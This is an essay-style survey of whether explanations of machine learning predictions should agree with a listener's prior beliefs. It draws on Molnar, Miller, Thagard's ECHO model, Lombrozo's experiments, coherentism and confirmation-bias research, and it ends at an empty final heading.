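# Whether explanations should fit the listener's prior beliefs

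## What does it mean for an explanation to fit a listener's beliefs?

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make the predictions of trained computer models understandable to people. Much of their thinking about what makes an explanation good comes from psychology and philosophy, including the idea that people accept an explanation more readily when it agrees with what they already think. Their lists of desirable properties therefore include agreement with prior beliefs. Not everyone agrees that it belongs there, since a listener's beliefs can be wrong, or right only for the cases the listener knows.

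In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the statistician Christoph Molnar imagines a model that predicts house prices. Most people are sure that a larger house costs more, but for a few houses the model's predicted price falls as the size goes up. The model learned this pattern in training because, through some complicated interaction with other features, the pattern made its predictions more accurate.

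Suppose the owner of one of those few houses asks why the predicted price is so low. The explanation could state that the house's size lowered the prediction, which the owner may find absurd enough to dismiss the whole explanation. It could mention only the neighbourhood, which the owner would accept more readily. Or it could state that the size raised the prediction, which would please the owner most but would be false about the model.

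### How a method explains a prediction

The owner cannot get the answer by inspecting the model, because it is a black box whose predictions are usually accurate but whose workings are too complex for a person to follow. The usual remedy is a separate explanation method. Honegger's (2018) master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes this as a procedure that takes the input and the model's prediction and returns an explanation of that prediction. In Honegger's example, the explanation states that a house's above-average size raised its price by 50k and its excellent location raised it by another 30k. An explanation that gives a number for each feature's contribution is called a feature attribution.

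LIME and SHAP are two well-known ways of producing the numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in 2016. Molnar's *LIME*, a chapter of the current edition, describes the method. It generates many variants of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model (often a linear one with a few features) to the results. Formally, it seeks the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(\hat f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures how far $g$ differs from the black box $\hat f$ near the input $x$, $\pi_x$ sets how wide that neighbourhood is, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how far each moves the expected prediction, and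 averages over every order of adding them. Suppose the average prediction is 400k and this house gets 480k. Size alone would move the expectation to 445k, and location alone would move it to 425k. Size then contributes 45k if it is added first and 55k if second, while location contributes 25k or 35k. The averages are 50k for size and 30k for location, which add up to the gap of 80k.

A counterfactual explanation instead states a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, for example that the bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had earned more. Molnar thinks a rejected applicant mostly wants to know this, rather than every factor that counts for or against a loan. For the awkward house, a counterfactual might state that the same house with one fewer room would have got a higher predicted price. The owner would, if anything, find this harder to accept than a negative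 number beside "size".

### Molnar's list of what makes an explanation good

In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar condenses a survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller of what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about explanation. He lists seven properties of good explanations. They are contrastive, meaning that they explain why a model made this prediction instead of another. They are selected, giving only one to three causes even if the world is more complex. They are social, so the right wording depends on who is listening. They focus on the abnormal, so two balconies may be the best explanation of a home's high price even if the good neighbourhood contributed just as much. They are also truthful, consistent with the listener's prior beliefs, and general and probable. Molnar admits that some of these properties conflict. Abnormal causes are rare by definition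 and general ones are not, so he favours the abnormal cause when there is one.

Molnar argues that good explanations should be consistent with the listener's prior beliefs, because people tend to devalue or ignore explanations that contradict what they believe. He attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour one's existing views. Some of these beliefs are personal, while others, such as political worldviews, are shared by whole groups. But he adds that this consistency is difficult to build into machine learning and would probably drastically reduce predictive performance. The remedies he mentions, such as forcing the predicted price never to fall as size grows, all change the model so that it behaves as the owner expects. They leave the explanation method unchanged.

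Molnar includes truthfulness in the list but finds it disturbing that truth is not what matters most to people. They care more that an explanation is short, offers a contrast and suits the social situation, and a short explanation leaves out part of the truth. He limits the list to explanations for lay people and people with little time. Someone who is debugging a model, or who is legally required to state every influence on a decision, needs a complete causal attribution and should ignore the list.

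Others adopted the list without much argument. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) repeats it, including consistency with prior belief. The paper's own explainability score depends on how many pieces of information go into the model, how many are in the explanation, and how strongly those pieces interact. The score leaves out beliefs, which is perhaps unsurprising, since measuring agreement with beliefs would require specifying whose beliefs they are.

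The third edition of the book, from March 2025, has a shorter introductory part and no chapter on human-friendly explanations, although the chapter on LIME still uses the phrase for explanations that are short and possibly contrastive. A new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, treats disagreement with what people know as useful. If a feature's effect contradicts a data scientist's domain knowledge, the cause may be a bug, such as swapped labels. Molnar also describes water supply forecasts from a competition he entered. An official deciding on drought measures might question and investigate a forecast after seeing that its explanation conflicts with what hydrologists know. An expert can therefore want an explanation because it may reveal the kind of conflict that puts off a homeowner.

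### Belief, model and world

The older chapter combines several demands under "truthful". A good explanation should prove true in reality. It should also match the model's prediction closely, which Molnar equates with fidelity. And it should apply to similar cases, so if a second balcony raises the price of one house, it should do the same for similar houses. An explanation can meet some of these demands and not others, as the house example shows, because what the owner believes about size, how the model uses it, and how it affects actual market prices are three separate things.

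If the owner's belief is fixed at "bigger costs more", the model and the market can each match or contradict it for the house in question, which gives four cases.

| Effect of size in the model | Effect of size in the market | An explanation that reports the model | An explanation that repeats the owner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises price | Raises price | Fits the belief; true of model and market | The same statement |
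| Lowers price | Lowers price | Contradicts the belief; true of model and market | False of both |
| Lowers price | Raises price | Contradicts the belief; true of the model only | True of the market only |
| Raises price | Lowers price | Fits the belief; true of the model only | The same statement |

When the model and the market both contradict the owner's belief, an explanation that repeats the belief is false, and the owner misses a chance to learn something about the local market. When the owner is right and the model is wrong, the same kind of explanation describes houses correctly but misdescribes the model, so it would mislead anyone trying to find the model's fault. When the owner and the model share a mistake, a faithful explanation reinforces the owner's error and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

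An owner who reads that size lowered the price cannot tell from that statement alone whether the model has found a real pattern or made a mistake. Good predictions are only limited evidence that the pattern is real. In Molnar's example the odd pattern improves the model's performance, which counts in its favour. But the *Introduction* to the third edition lists models that learned shortcuts, including a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files and a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. These shortcuts did not hurt performance on the test set, presumably because the test data had the same quirks.

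"True of the world" can mean that a pattern holds in the data or that one thing causes another. *Goals of Interpretability* describes a medical case in which the two differ. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model which predicted that emergency patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. Asthma is a known risk factor for pneumonia, so the prediction contradicted medical knowledge. Yet the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics. The model had no features describing that later treatment. "Asthma lowers the risk" was therefore true of the model and of those patients under the care they received. It was false as a claim about what asthma does to someone with pneumonia, and dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who could wait. Similarly, the larger houses on a street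 might sell for less because they are older, even though adding a room to any of them would raise its price.

In the third edition, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the black box's prediction, and accuracy as how well the explanation predicts unseen data. An explanation with high fidelity to an accurate model is also accurate. If the model is poor, an explanation can have high fidelity and low accuracy, which is fine as long as the aim is to explain the model. Neither term covers the causal question in the asthma case, since a model can predict well for unseen patients from the same hospitals and still be wrong about what would happen if the treatment changed.

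Even "true of the model" is not a fully definite standard, because LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood it considers around the input. Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with the method. In his example, three widths give three different local lines for a model with a single feature, so the feature's effect at the same point could come out as positive, negative or absent. He advises trying different settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense, though he calls this unfortunate. An analyst who is sure that size raises prices could follow that advice in good faith and stop at the first width that agrees. The analyst's belief would then have shaped the explanation, even though nobody built it into the method.

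### Two senses of "general"

The last item on Molnar's list, generality, is ambiguous too. He means that an explanation covers many cases, and he measures this by its support, which is the number of instances the explanation applies to divided by the total number of instances. "The house is expensive because it is big" does well on this measure. If a model followed that rule for 970 houses out of 1,000, the rule would have a support of 0.97, but the owners of the other 30 houses would have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

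A method can also be general in the sense that it works for any model, domain and user. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls generality across models "portability". LIME is highly portable because it only needs to send inputs to a model and read the predictions, so it can explain a spam filter as well as a price model. But each of its explanations holds only near one input. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues more broadly that most available methods produce approximations that resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations, and that if so, these approximations will at best be reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole.

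A prior belief, by contrast, may apply widely within one subject but not outside it. The belief that bigger houses cost more holds for nearly every house on the market, but an explanation method with that rule built in would be useless for predictions about pneumonia or spam. It would also fail for the few houses where extra size lowers the price.

Honegger argues in a thesis that it would be counter-productive for an explanation method to require coherence with the listener's prior beliefs. Honegger grants that people often ignore information that does not match their prior knowledge, but holds that coherence with that knowledge trades off against truthfulness, because the knowledge is often valid only in a specific domain.

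## Why would agreement with prior beliefs make an explanation better?

The idea that Honegger argues against came to AI research from a theory of how scientists choose between hypotheses. In *Explanatory coherence* (1989), the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people accept a hypothesis when it fits with all the other propositions under consideration better than its competitors do. Thagard applied the theory to Lavoisier's case for oxygen, Darwin's case against creationism and the reasoning of juries. None of these examples involves one person explaining something to another.

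### Thagard's seven principles

*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) restates the theory as seven principles. Two propositions "cohere" if they hold together and "incohere" if they resist holding together.

1. Symmetry. If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
2. Explanation. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help it do the explaining. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker all these ties are.
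3. Analogy. Similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
4. Data priority. A proposition that describes an observation has some acceptability of its own, before any hypothesis explains it.
5. Contradiction. Propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition. Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless they are parts of one larger explanation.
7. Acceptability. How acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. It falls if the proposition explains only a few of many relevant observations.

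The 1989 list had no principle of competition. According to a course summary from Middlebury College, its seventh principle was that the coherence of the whole system comes from these local ties.

Data priority keeps Thagard's theory from favoring a story just because it is coherent. Observations start with some credibility because experience shows that they are usually right, while a hypothesis has to gain credibility by explaining something. A person may still reject an observation that doesn't fit with anything acceptable.

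### How ECHO decides what to accept

Thagard implemented the principles in a computer program called ECHO. A programmer tells it which propositions are observations, which hypotheses explain what, and which propositions contradict each other. ECHO makes a unit for each proposition. It joins the units of coherent propositions with excitatory links, which have positive weights, and those of incoherent propositions with inhibitory links, which have negative weights. A special evidence unit, whose activation stays at 1, has an excitatory link to every observation. All other units normally start at 0.

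ECHO then updates every unit at once, over and over, until the values stop changing. The new activation of unit $j$ is

$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1-\theta) + \begin{cases} net_j\,(1 - a_j(t)) & \text{if } net_j > 0 \\ net_j\,(a_j(t) + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $net_j = \sum_i w_{ij}a_i(t)$ is the sum of the neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The decay $\theta$ pulls every unit back towards 0. A final value near 1 means acceptance and one near −1 means rejection. Thagard's default settings are 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for decay. He chose them after about a thousand runs on most of the major examples, which showed that the network settles well as long as excitation is low relative to inhibition. The result is an approximation. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* proves that the problem of maximising coherence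 is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Suppose a large house sells for surprisingly little. One explanation is that its size put buyers off, and a rival is that the busy road did. In the first cycle, only the observation's value changes, rising from 0 to 0.04. In the second, it reaches 0.076, and each rival receives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. From then on, each rival also lowers the other's value. With one observation and nothing else to separate them, both end at 0.17.

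The owner also believes that extra size never puts buyers off, which contradicts the first explanation. The effect of adding this belief depends on where it gets its activation. The table gives the settled values, which all use Thagard's default settings.

| Network | "Size put buyers off" | "The road put buyers off" | "Size never puts buyers off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation, no belief | 0.17 | 0.17 | – |
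| Belief added, with nothing to support it | 0.52 | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| The same, but the belief starts at 1 | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Belief starts at 0 but explains an observation of its own | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| As in the row above, and size explains a second observation | 0.60 | −0.23 | −0.30 |

The network rejects an unsupported belief because the size explanation receives activation from the sale and the belief receives none. The belief's activation even becomes negative, which, multiplied by a negative weight, adds to the activation of the size explanation. This is a quirk of the arithmetic and not a sensible way to reason. If the belief starts at 1, as though the owner were already certain, the network accepts it over the size explanation without any new evidence. The network also does this when the belief starts at 0 but explains an observation, for example that larger houses nearby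 sold for more. It can still reject that belief if two people who viewed the house say that it was too big to heat, which only the size explanation covers. Giving each side one observation is artificially even, since a real owner's belief might rest on dozens of sales.

### How coherence became advice for AI

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the survey that Molnar condensed, names four main criteria by which people judge explanations: probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs. The fourth comes from Thagard, whose seven principles Miller describes as concerning how explanations relate to prior belief. Miller cites the principle that a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and restates it as the claim that people more readily accept explanations consistent with their prior beliefs.

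That restatement changes the theory. In Thagard's principle, the hypothesis coheres with what it explains, such as the low sale price, and the listener's prior beliefs are not part of the principle. Miller's reading has some basis in Thagard's line of research. A later chapter, *Making Sense*, describes maximising explanatory coherence as accepting the explanations "that fit best with the rest of our beliefs". But those beliefs include everything the person has observed, and in ECHO all the activation comes from the observations. Agreement with whatever one listener happens to believe is a much weaker property. The owner who starts out certain and the owner who has seen the sales figures will both favour the road as the explanation, so a designer who checks only for agreement cannot tell them apart.

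Miller advises designers that a system meant to state the most likely causes can use simplicity, generality and coherence to choose among them, while a system meant to build trust should rank these criteria "beside or even above likelihood". The first recommendation is fairly harmless, but the second would allow a system to pass over the likelier cause because the listener would find another one easier to accept. Miller does call truth a necessary condition for a good explanation, but says in a footnote that a fact meets this condition if it is true or if the listener considers it likely, so a false statement that matches the listener's belief could pass.

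The list also gained authority as others repeated it. *Explainable AI* (2017), an earlier paper by Miller and colleagues, reports that people prefer explanations that are simpler, more general and coherent. It cites the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's experiments for simplicity and generality, and Thagard's 1989 paper for coherence. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) credits all three preferences to Lombrozo. A reader of that article would reasonably assume that experiments had shown that people prefer explanations consistent with their beliefs.

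### What the experiments tested

The experiments behind the list are mostly about simplicity. In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall tested Thagard's predictions that people prefer explanations with fewer causes and explanations that explain more. They told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and had an upset stomach. Some participants judged an explanation that covered one symptom, for example that she had stopped exercising. Others judged three such causes together, or the single explanation that she was pregnant. Participants rated pregnancy above the three causes together, whether they were judging how probable the explanation was or how good. They also preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms. The study did not vary whether an explanation agreed with what participants already believed.

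Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that the participants may have chosen the single cause because it was more probable, not because it was simpler. If the four conditions are about equally common, having one of them is more probable than having three at once. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked how probable each cause was, and for every story, the product of the three causes' probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause.

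Lombrozo tested the effects of simplicity and frequency separately by inventing diseases on an alien planet. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two others cause one each. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, 96% of those given no frequency information chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. When two single diseases each explained both symptoms and differed only in how common they were, 92% chose the more common one.

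The second experiment gave 144 participants the frequency of each disease, in eight versions. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If those two occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, more than a third of the participants in this version chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, 71% did. Participants chose the single disease less often as it became less likely. Lombrozo notes that this counts against Thagard's theory, which predicts that people choose the simpler explanation whatever the frequencies. Participants' choices matched those of someone who weighs the frequencies correctly but starts out thinking the simpler explanation is about four times as likely as the other.

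In the third experiment, 108 participants watched screens of aliens with and without each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. Those who had committed to a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. In the fourth, most of the preference for simplicity disappeared once the probabilities clearly favoured the complex explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference also depends on causal structure. It was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, and it reversed under another structure.

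None of Lombrozo's experiments tested coherence with prior beliefs. She used nonsense symptoms, such as sore minttels, so that participants could not rely on what they already believed about which symptoms go together. But other prior beliefs may still have influenced their answers. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the possibility that people favour a single disease because they assume diseases are rare. If so, part of the preference for simplicity comes from background knowledge.

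Two other lines of research come closer. Ranney and Schank (1995), in *Protocol Modeling, Bifurcation/Bootstrapping, And Convince Me*, report that ECHO predicted how believable people would find the statements in a text, whereas earlier work had only fitted the program to people's reasoning afterwards. This tests coherence as Thagard defined it, over a whole set of propositions. Miller also describes a study by Preston and Epley, who gave participants a claim that psychologists accept but most of the public has never heard of. Some participants listed observations that the claim could explain, some listed observations that could explain the claim, and a control group did neither. Both groups that made lists then judged the claim more probable than the control group did. Thagard's principle of symmetry would lead one to expect this effect in both directions. The result is also slightly worrying,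 because the participants had learned nothing new about whether the claim was true.

*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) reports an AI study in which Maruf and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a logistic regression model. One kind agreed with accepted beliefs, while the other explained more observations with the same amount of theory. Users liked the two about equally and gave them similar ratings on attributes such as completeness and helpfulness. The summary finds strong support in the AI literature for agreement with beliefs, but one of the works it cites for this is Miller's survey. So the psychology gives good evidence that people weigh an explanation against other things they accept, but much less evidence that agreement with a listener's beliefs is a separate preference of the same standing as simplicity.

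### When a belief is a reason to doubt an explanation

There is a good argument that people should give some weight to their prior beliefs when they judge an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists, among the questions in this field, when someone who already has a set of beliefs is justified in accepting new information. Well-founded beliefs summarise earlier evidence, so an explanation that contradicts them also contradicts that evidence and should get more scrutiny before anyone accepts it. A doctor who reads that asthma protects pneumonia patients is right to be suspicious, because the claim conflicts with what medicine has learned about asthma.

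Philosophers of science call this virtue conservatism. In *The Web of Belief* (1970), W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian advise that a new hypothesis should conflict with as few earlier beliefs as possible. They imagine an amateur magician who names the card that someone has drawn. Luck would conflict with our belief that he would hardly offer to perform a trick that had a one in fifty-two chance of working. Telepathy would conflict with most of what we believe about the world. Sleight of hand is the preferable explanation because it conflicts only with our confidence that we would have noticed it.

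*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* applies the idea to machine learning but limits it to "warranted" beliefs. These are either background information, such as probabilities taken from data, or generally accepted claims, such as that obesity raises the chance of a heart attack. Without this limit, conservatism seems to let people justify a belief by the fact that they hold it. A discussion of the philosopher Ted Poston's work in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* gives the example of a man who thinks a cat is on a mat, and whose reason for thinking so would be that he thinks so. Poston replies that a background belief can support others even when the believer could not sensibly offer it as a reason.

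The argument is weaker for explanations of a model, because the owner's experience of the housing market is evidence about the model only as far as the model has learned the market correctly. So if an explanation conflicts with a well-founded belief, that is a reason to check both the model and the explanation method, but not to change the explanation to fit the belief.

### Does coherence make a claim more likely to be true?

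If two independent witnesses tell the same story, people usually take their agreement as a sign that the story is true. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that agreement supports the story even if neither witness has any credibility alone. That would support coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they support each other. But Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) sets out a theorem by Michael Huemer showing that BonJour's claim, put in terms of probability, is false.

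Let $A$ be the event, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the two witnesses' reports of it. If neither report alone changes the probability of $A$, each witness must be just as likely to make their report whether or not $A$ happened, so $P(W_1 \mid A) = P(W_1 \mid \neg A)$ and $P(W_2 \mid A) = P(W_2 \mid \neg A)$. If the witnesses are independent, the probability of getting both reports is the product of their separate probabilities, whether or not $A$ happened. This product is the same in either case, so the two reports together also leave the probability of $A$ unchanged, as would any number of reports from such witnesses.

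The result is different if the witnesses have even a little credibility. Suppose $A$ has a prior probability of 10%, and each witness is twice as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the probability to 18%, two raise it to 31% and five raise it to 78%. Erik Olsson concluded in 2005 that coherence cannot create credibility "from scratch", but can multiply credibility that is already there. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a related proof in 2003. Other results in this literature show that a more coherent body of information is not always more probable than a less coherent one.

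When an explanation agrees with the owner's belief, the agreement supports what they agree on if each tends to be right and neither was copied from the other. If the belief is no better than a guess, the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the explanation method took its answer from the belief, because the explanation is then not separate evidence.

Poston accepts the theorem but thinks that Huemer and Olsson read too much into it. It shows that each report must be relevant for the reports together to count as evidence, but not that a person must be moved by each report before noticing that they fit. Poston once saw an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom at night and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said it too. His children often pretended to see animals, so he would have ignored any one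 of these events alone. Together they led him to search the room, and he found a snake. On Poston's account, the fit between the three events made each of them count as evidence.

A companion paper, Poston's *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), uses ECHO to examine the same results, since earlier work had not addressed how they bear on different conceptions of coherence. ECHO suits this purpose in one way, because it evaluates all the propositions together instead of one after another. But it also links every observation to the evidence unit, so observation reports have some credibility before anything coheres with them. It is therefore hard to see how ECHO could support BonJour's stronger claim, and it does not support giving an explanation credit for agreeing with an unsupported belief.

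Coherence can mislead even when the observations are good, and many highly coherent theories in the history of science turned out to be false. Thagard later argued more narrowly that a theory is probably getting closer to the truth if it keeps explaining new kinds of facts and if scientists find deeper mechanisms that explain why it works. This demanding test takes years to apply, and a listener's sense that an explanation sounds right can't replace it.

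The history of stomach ulcers shows how the conservative preference can count against a correct explanation. Through the 1970s, medical scientists believed that excess acid caused ulcers and that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Both beliefs were reasonable at the time, and both conflicted with the explanation Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed in 1983, that bacteria cause ulcers. Warren and Marshall also explained how the bacteria survive, by burrowing beneath the mucous layer and producing enzymes that neutralise the acid. This made the new explanation easier to accept by changing their colleagues' beliefs rather than the explanation itself.

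Thagard has described this episode as a triumph of coherence. Khalifa, in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, disagrees. He grants that someone who sees more connections between a fact and other relevant facts understands it better, but thinks that good scientific method accounts for this without any appeal to coherence. Scientists compare the plausible explanations against evidence and believe the one that does best, using a process that could not easily have led them to a false belief. Warren and Marshall asked their patients about diet, travel, drugs and contact with animals to rule out other causes. They also had a second pathologist examine 40 of the samples without knowing the earlier results, and he agreed in 36 cases about whether gastritis was present. By Khalifa's standard, a homeowner who accepts a true explanation only because it matches what he already thought has understood little,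 because he has not compared it with any alternatives.

### What is the explanation for?

Thagard's theory is about which explanation to believe. Someone explaining a prediction to a listener may also have to choose among several true explanations. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, imagines a company that went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the explanation about taxes, since government does not choose a company's managers. A shareholder in a company in a low-tax state learns more from the one about management. Leake counts Thagard among the theorists whose criteria ignore such goals. His program ACCEPTER evaluates explanations of surprising news events by whether they give the information a particular goal requires.

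Leake also gives an account of why people ask for explanations, which makes agreement with prior beliefs seem an odd goal. People mostly ask when something conflicts with their expectations, which shows that their beliefs are wrong or incomplete. Sometimes they only need a missing fact. The owner may not have known about plans to widen the road, and can learn of them without giving up any belief about size. At other times the belief about size caused the surprise, and if the explanation preserves that belief, the next house will surprise the owner again. Miller lists the nine dimensions on which Leake evaluates explanations, including predictive power, causal force and whether the cause can be repaired or blocked. Agreement with prior beliefs is not among them, and one of the nine, distinctiveness, favours surprising causes.

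Goals do not guarantee honesty, however, because the explainer has goals too. Leake borrows a scene from the film *Breaking Away* in which a used car stalls during a test drive. The salesman tells the buyer he must have put in expensive petrol by mistake, which this car hates. He knows this is false, but it explains away the stall and makes the car sound cheap to run.

Weld and Bansal raise the same issue for AI, asking whether an explanation is mainly meant to convince people to accept the computer's conclusion, perhaps with a simple and plausible but unlikely story, or to teach them what is most likely true. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people reason badly, and merely presenting an explanation of a claim makes people think the claim more likely. Weld and Bansal ask, "Should an explanation system exploit human limitations or seek to protect us from them?" They do not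 answer directly, but they propose making explanations interactive, so that users can keep asking until they are satisfied. This would help a homeowner who is puzzled by the first answer, but one who hears what he already believed may be satisfied at once and ask nothing more.

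## Do people ignore explanations that contradict what they believe?

Molnar wants explanations to fit the listener's beliefs because people devalue or ignore those that don't. These are different reactions, and some psychologists have described a third, in which contrary information strengthens people's existing beliefs. Suppose the homeowner is 90% sure that extra size never lowers a price, and he reads an explanation reliable enough that it should lower his confidence to 70%. If he ignores it, he stays at 90%. If he gives it too little weight, he might end at 85%. If it backfires, he ends at 95%. A designer who expects owners to ignore the explanation might not bother to show it, and one who expects it to backfire has a reason to hide it. But if owners only give it too little weight, the designer can offer better evidence.

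The owner could also accept that size lowered the model's prediction and conclude that the model is wrong. His belief about the market would stay at 90% even though he had understood the explanation. Researchers who measured only that belief would wrongly conclude that he had ignored the explanation.

### The classic evidence

On confirmation bias, Molnar cites a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nickerson considers the bias common and mostly unintentional. It is stronger when people are firmly committed to a belief or want a particular conclusion to be true, and when the evidence is ambiguous or its source seems credible.

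Some of the best-known research covers only how people search for evidence. In 1960, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased, but many participants guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and proposed only sets that fitted their guess. They failed to look for contrary evidence, which is different from dismissing an explanation that provides it.

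In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the classic study of how people treat evidence they did not look for. They recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states with different laws. Some students read that the first study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the second found that it did not, while others read the reverse. The quality of the methods therefore could not explain any difference in how students rated the studies.

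Students on both sides found the study that supported their own view more convincing and better conducted. Although everyone had read one study for each side, supporters of the death penalty reported at the end that they had become more favourable to it, and opponents less favourable. But the students did not ignore the contrary study; they read it closely enough to find reasons to reject it. A brief statement of its result tended to move them towards it, and they moved back after reading about its methods and the criticisms of them.

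The students' reports of becoming more extreme are weaker evidence than their ratings of the studies, because Lord and colleagues asked them how their views had changed since the start of the session. Someone who has just spent an hour defending a position may feel firmer about it even if their view hasn't changed.

### How often does contrary information backfire?

The idea of a backfire effect became popular after a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They showed participants a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons and that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

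In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, covering 52 politically divisive issues chosen because a backfire seemed likely. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. This does not prove that backfire never happens, but a designer has little reason to expect it.

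Later research with chatbots suggests the same. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they strengthened anyone's views.

There is better evidence that people give contrary information too little weight, or at least that it moves them only a little. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reviews meta-analyses of attempts to correct conspiracy theories and related misinformation. The corrections reliably have some effect, but it is usually modest and often shrinks or disappears among people highly committed to the belief.

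### When is it reasonable to discount an explanation?

Someone who changes their mind only slightly after hearing an explanation that contradicts their belief is not necessarily biased, since a well-founded belief is a good reason to doubt the explanation. Bayes' rule shows how much doubt is reasonable.

Suppose the homeowner thinks there is only a 5% chance that the size of his house lowers its market price, while a neighbour puts the chance at 50%. Both think there is an 80% chance that a website's explanation tool works, in which case what it states is true. Otherwise it is broken, and its statements are no better than a coin toss. The tool now states that the size lowers the price. If that is true, the chance of getting this statement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and if it is false, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. By the rule,

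$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

where $C$ is the claim about size and $E$ is the tool's statement. The last fraction is 9 for both of them, so each should multiply their odds by nine. The neighbour goes from 50% to 90% and the owner from 5% to 32%. The owner still thinks the claim is probably false, and an observer might call him stubborn, but he has given the statement exactly as much weight as his neighbour has.

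The neighbour should still think there is an 80% chance that the tool works, but the owner's estimate should fall to 29%, because to him a broken tool is now the more likely explanation for such an odd statement. If the tool then outputs a claim about the garden that both were undecided about, the neighbour should become 90% sure of it and the owner only 64%. The owner is right to discount the tool's explanations given what he believed at the start, though he may have been wrong to be so confident about house sizes.

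Both people in this example move in the same direction, as they must when they agree on how likely the statement is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows that rational people can move in opposite directions when they disagree about some other relevant matter. Suppose the owner suspects that the website belongs to a firm that buys large houses cheaply. He thinks the firm would make this statement to 60% of owners whose house's size raises its price, but to only 20% of those whose house's size lowers it, since it has less to gain from them. For him, the statement is evidence against the claim and should lower his belief in it from 5% to about 2%.

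Polarisation alone therefore does not show whether the students in the death penalty study reasoned well or badly. Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to trust a study more when its result fits what one already has good reason to believe. But they objected that the students then used the same studies to become surer of that belief. A student who rejects a study because they are already sure that capital punishment deters murder has learned nothing new about whether it does, so they should not become more certain.

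### What happens when an AI explanation disagrees?

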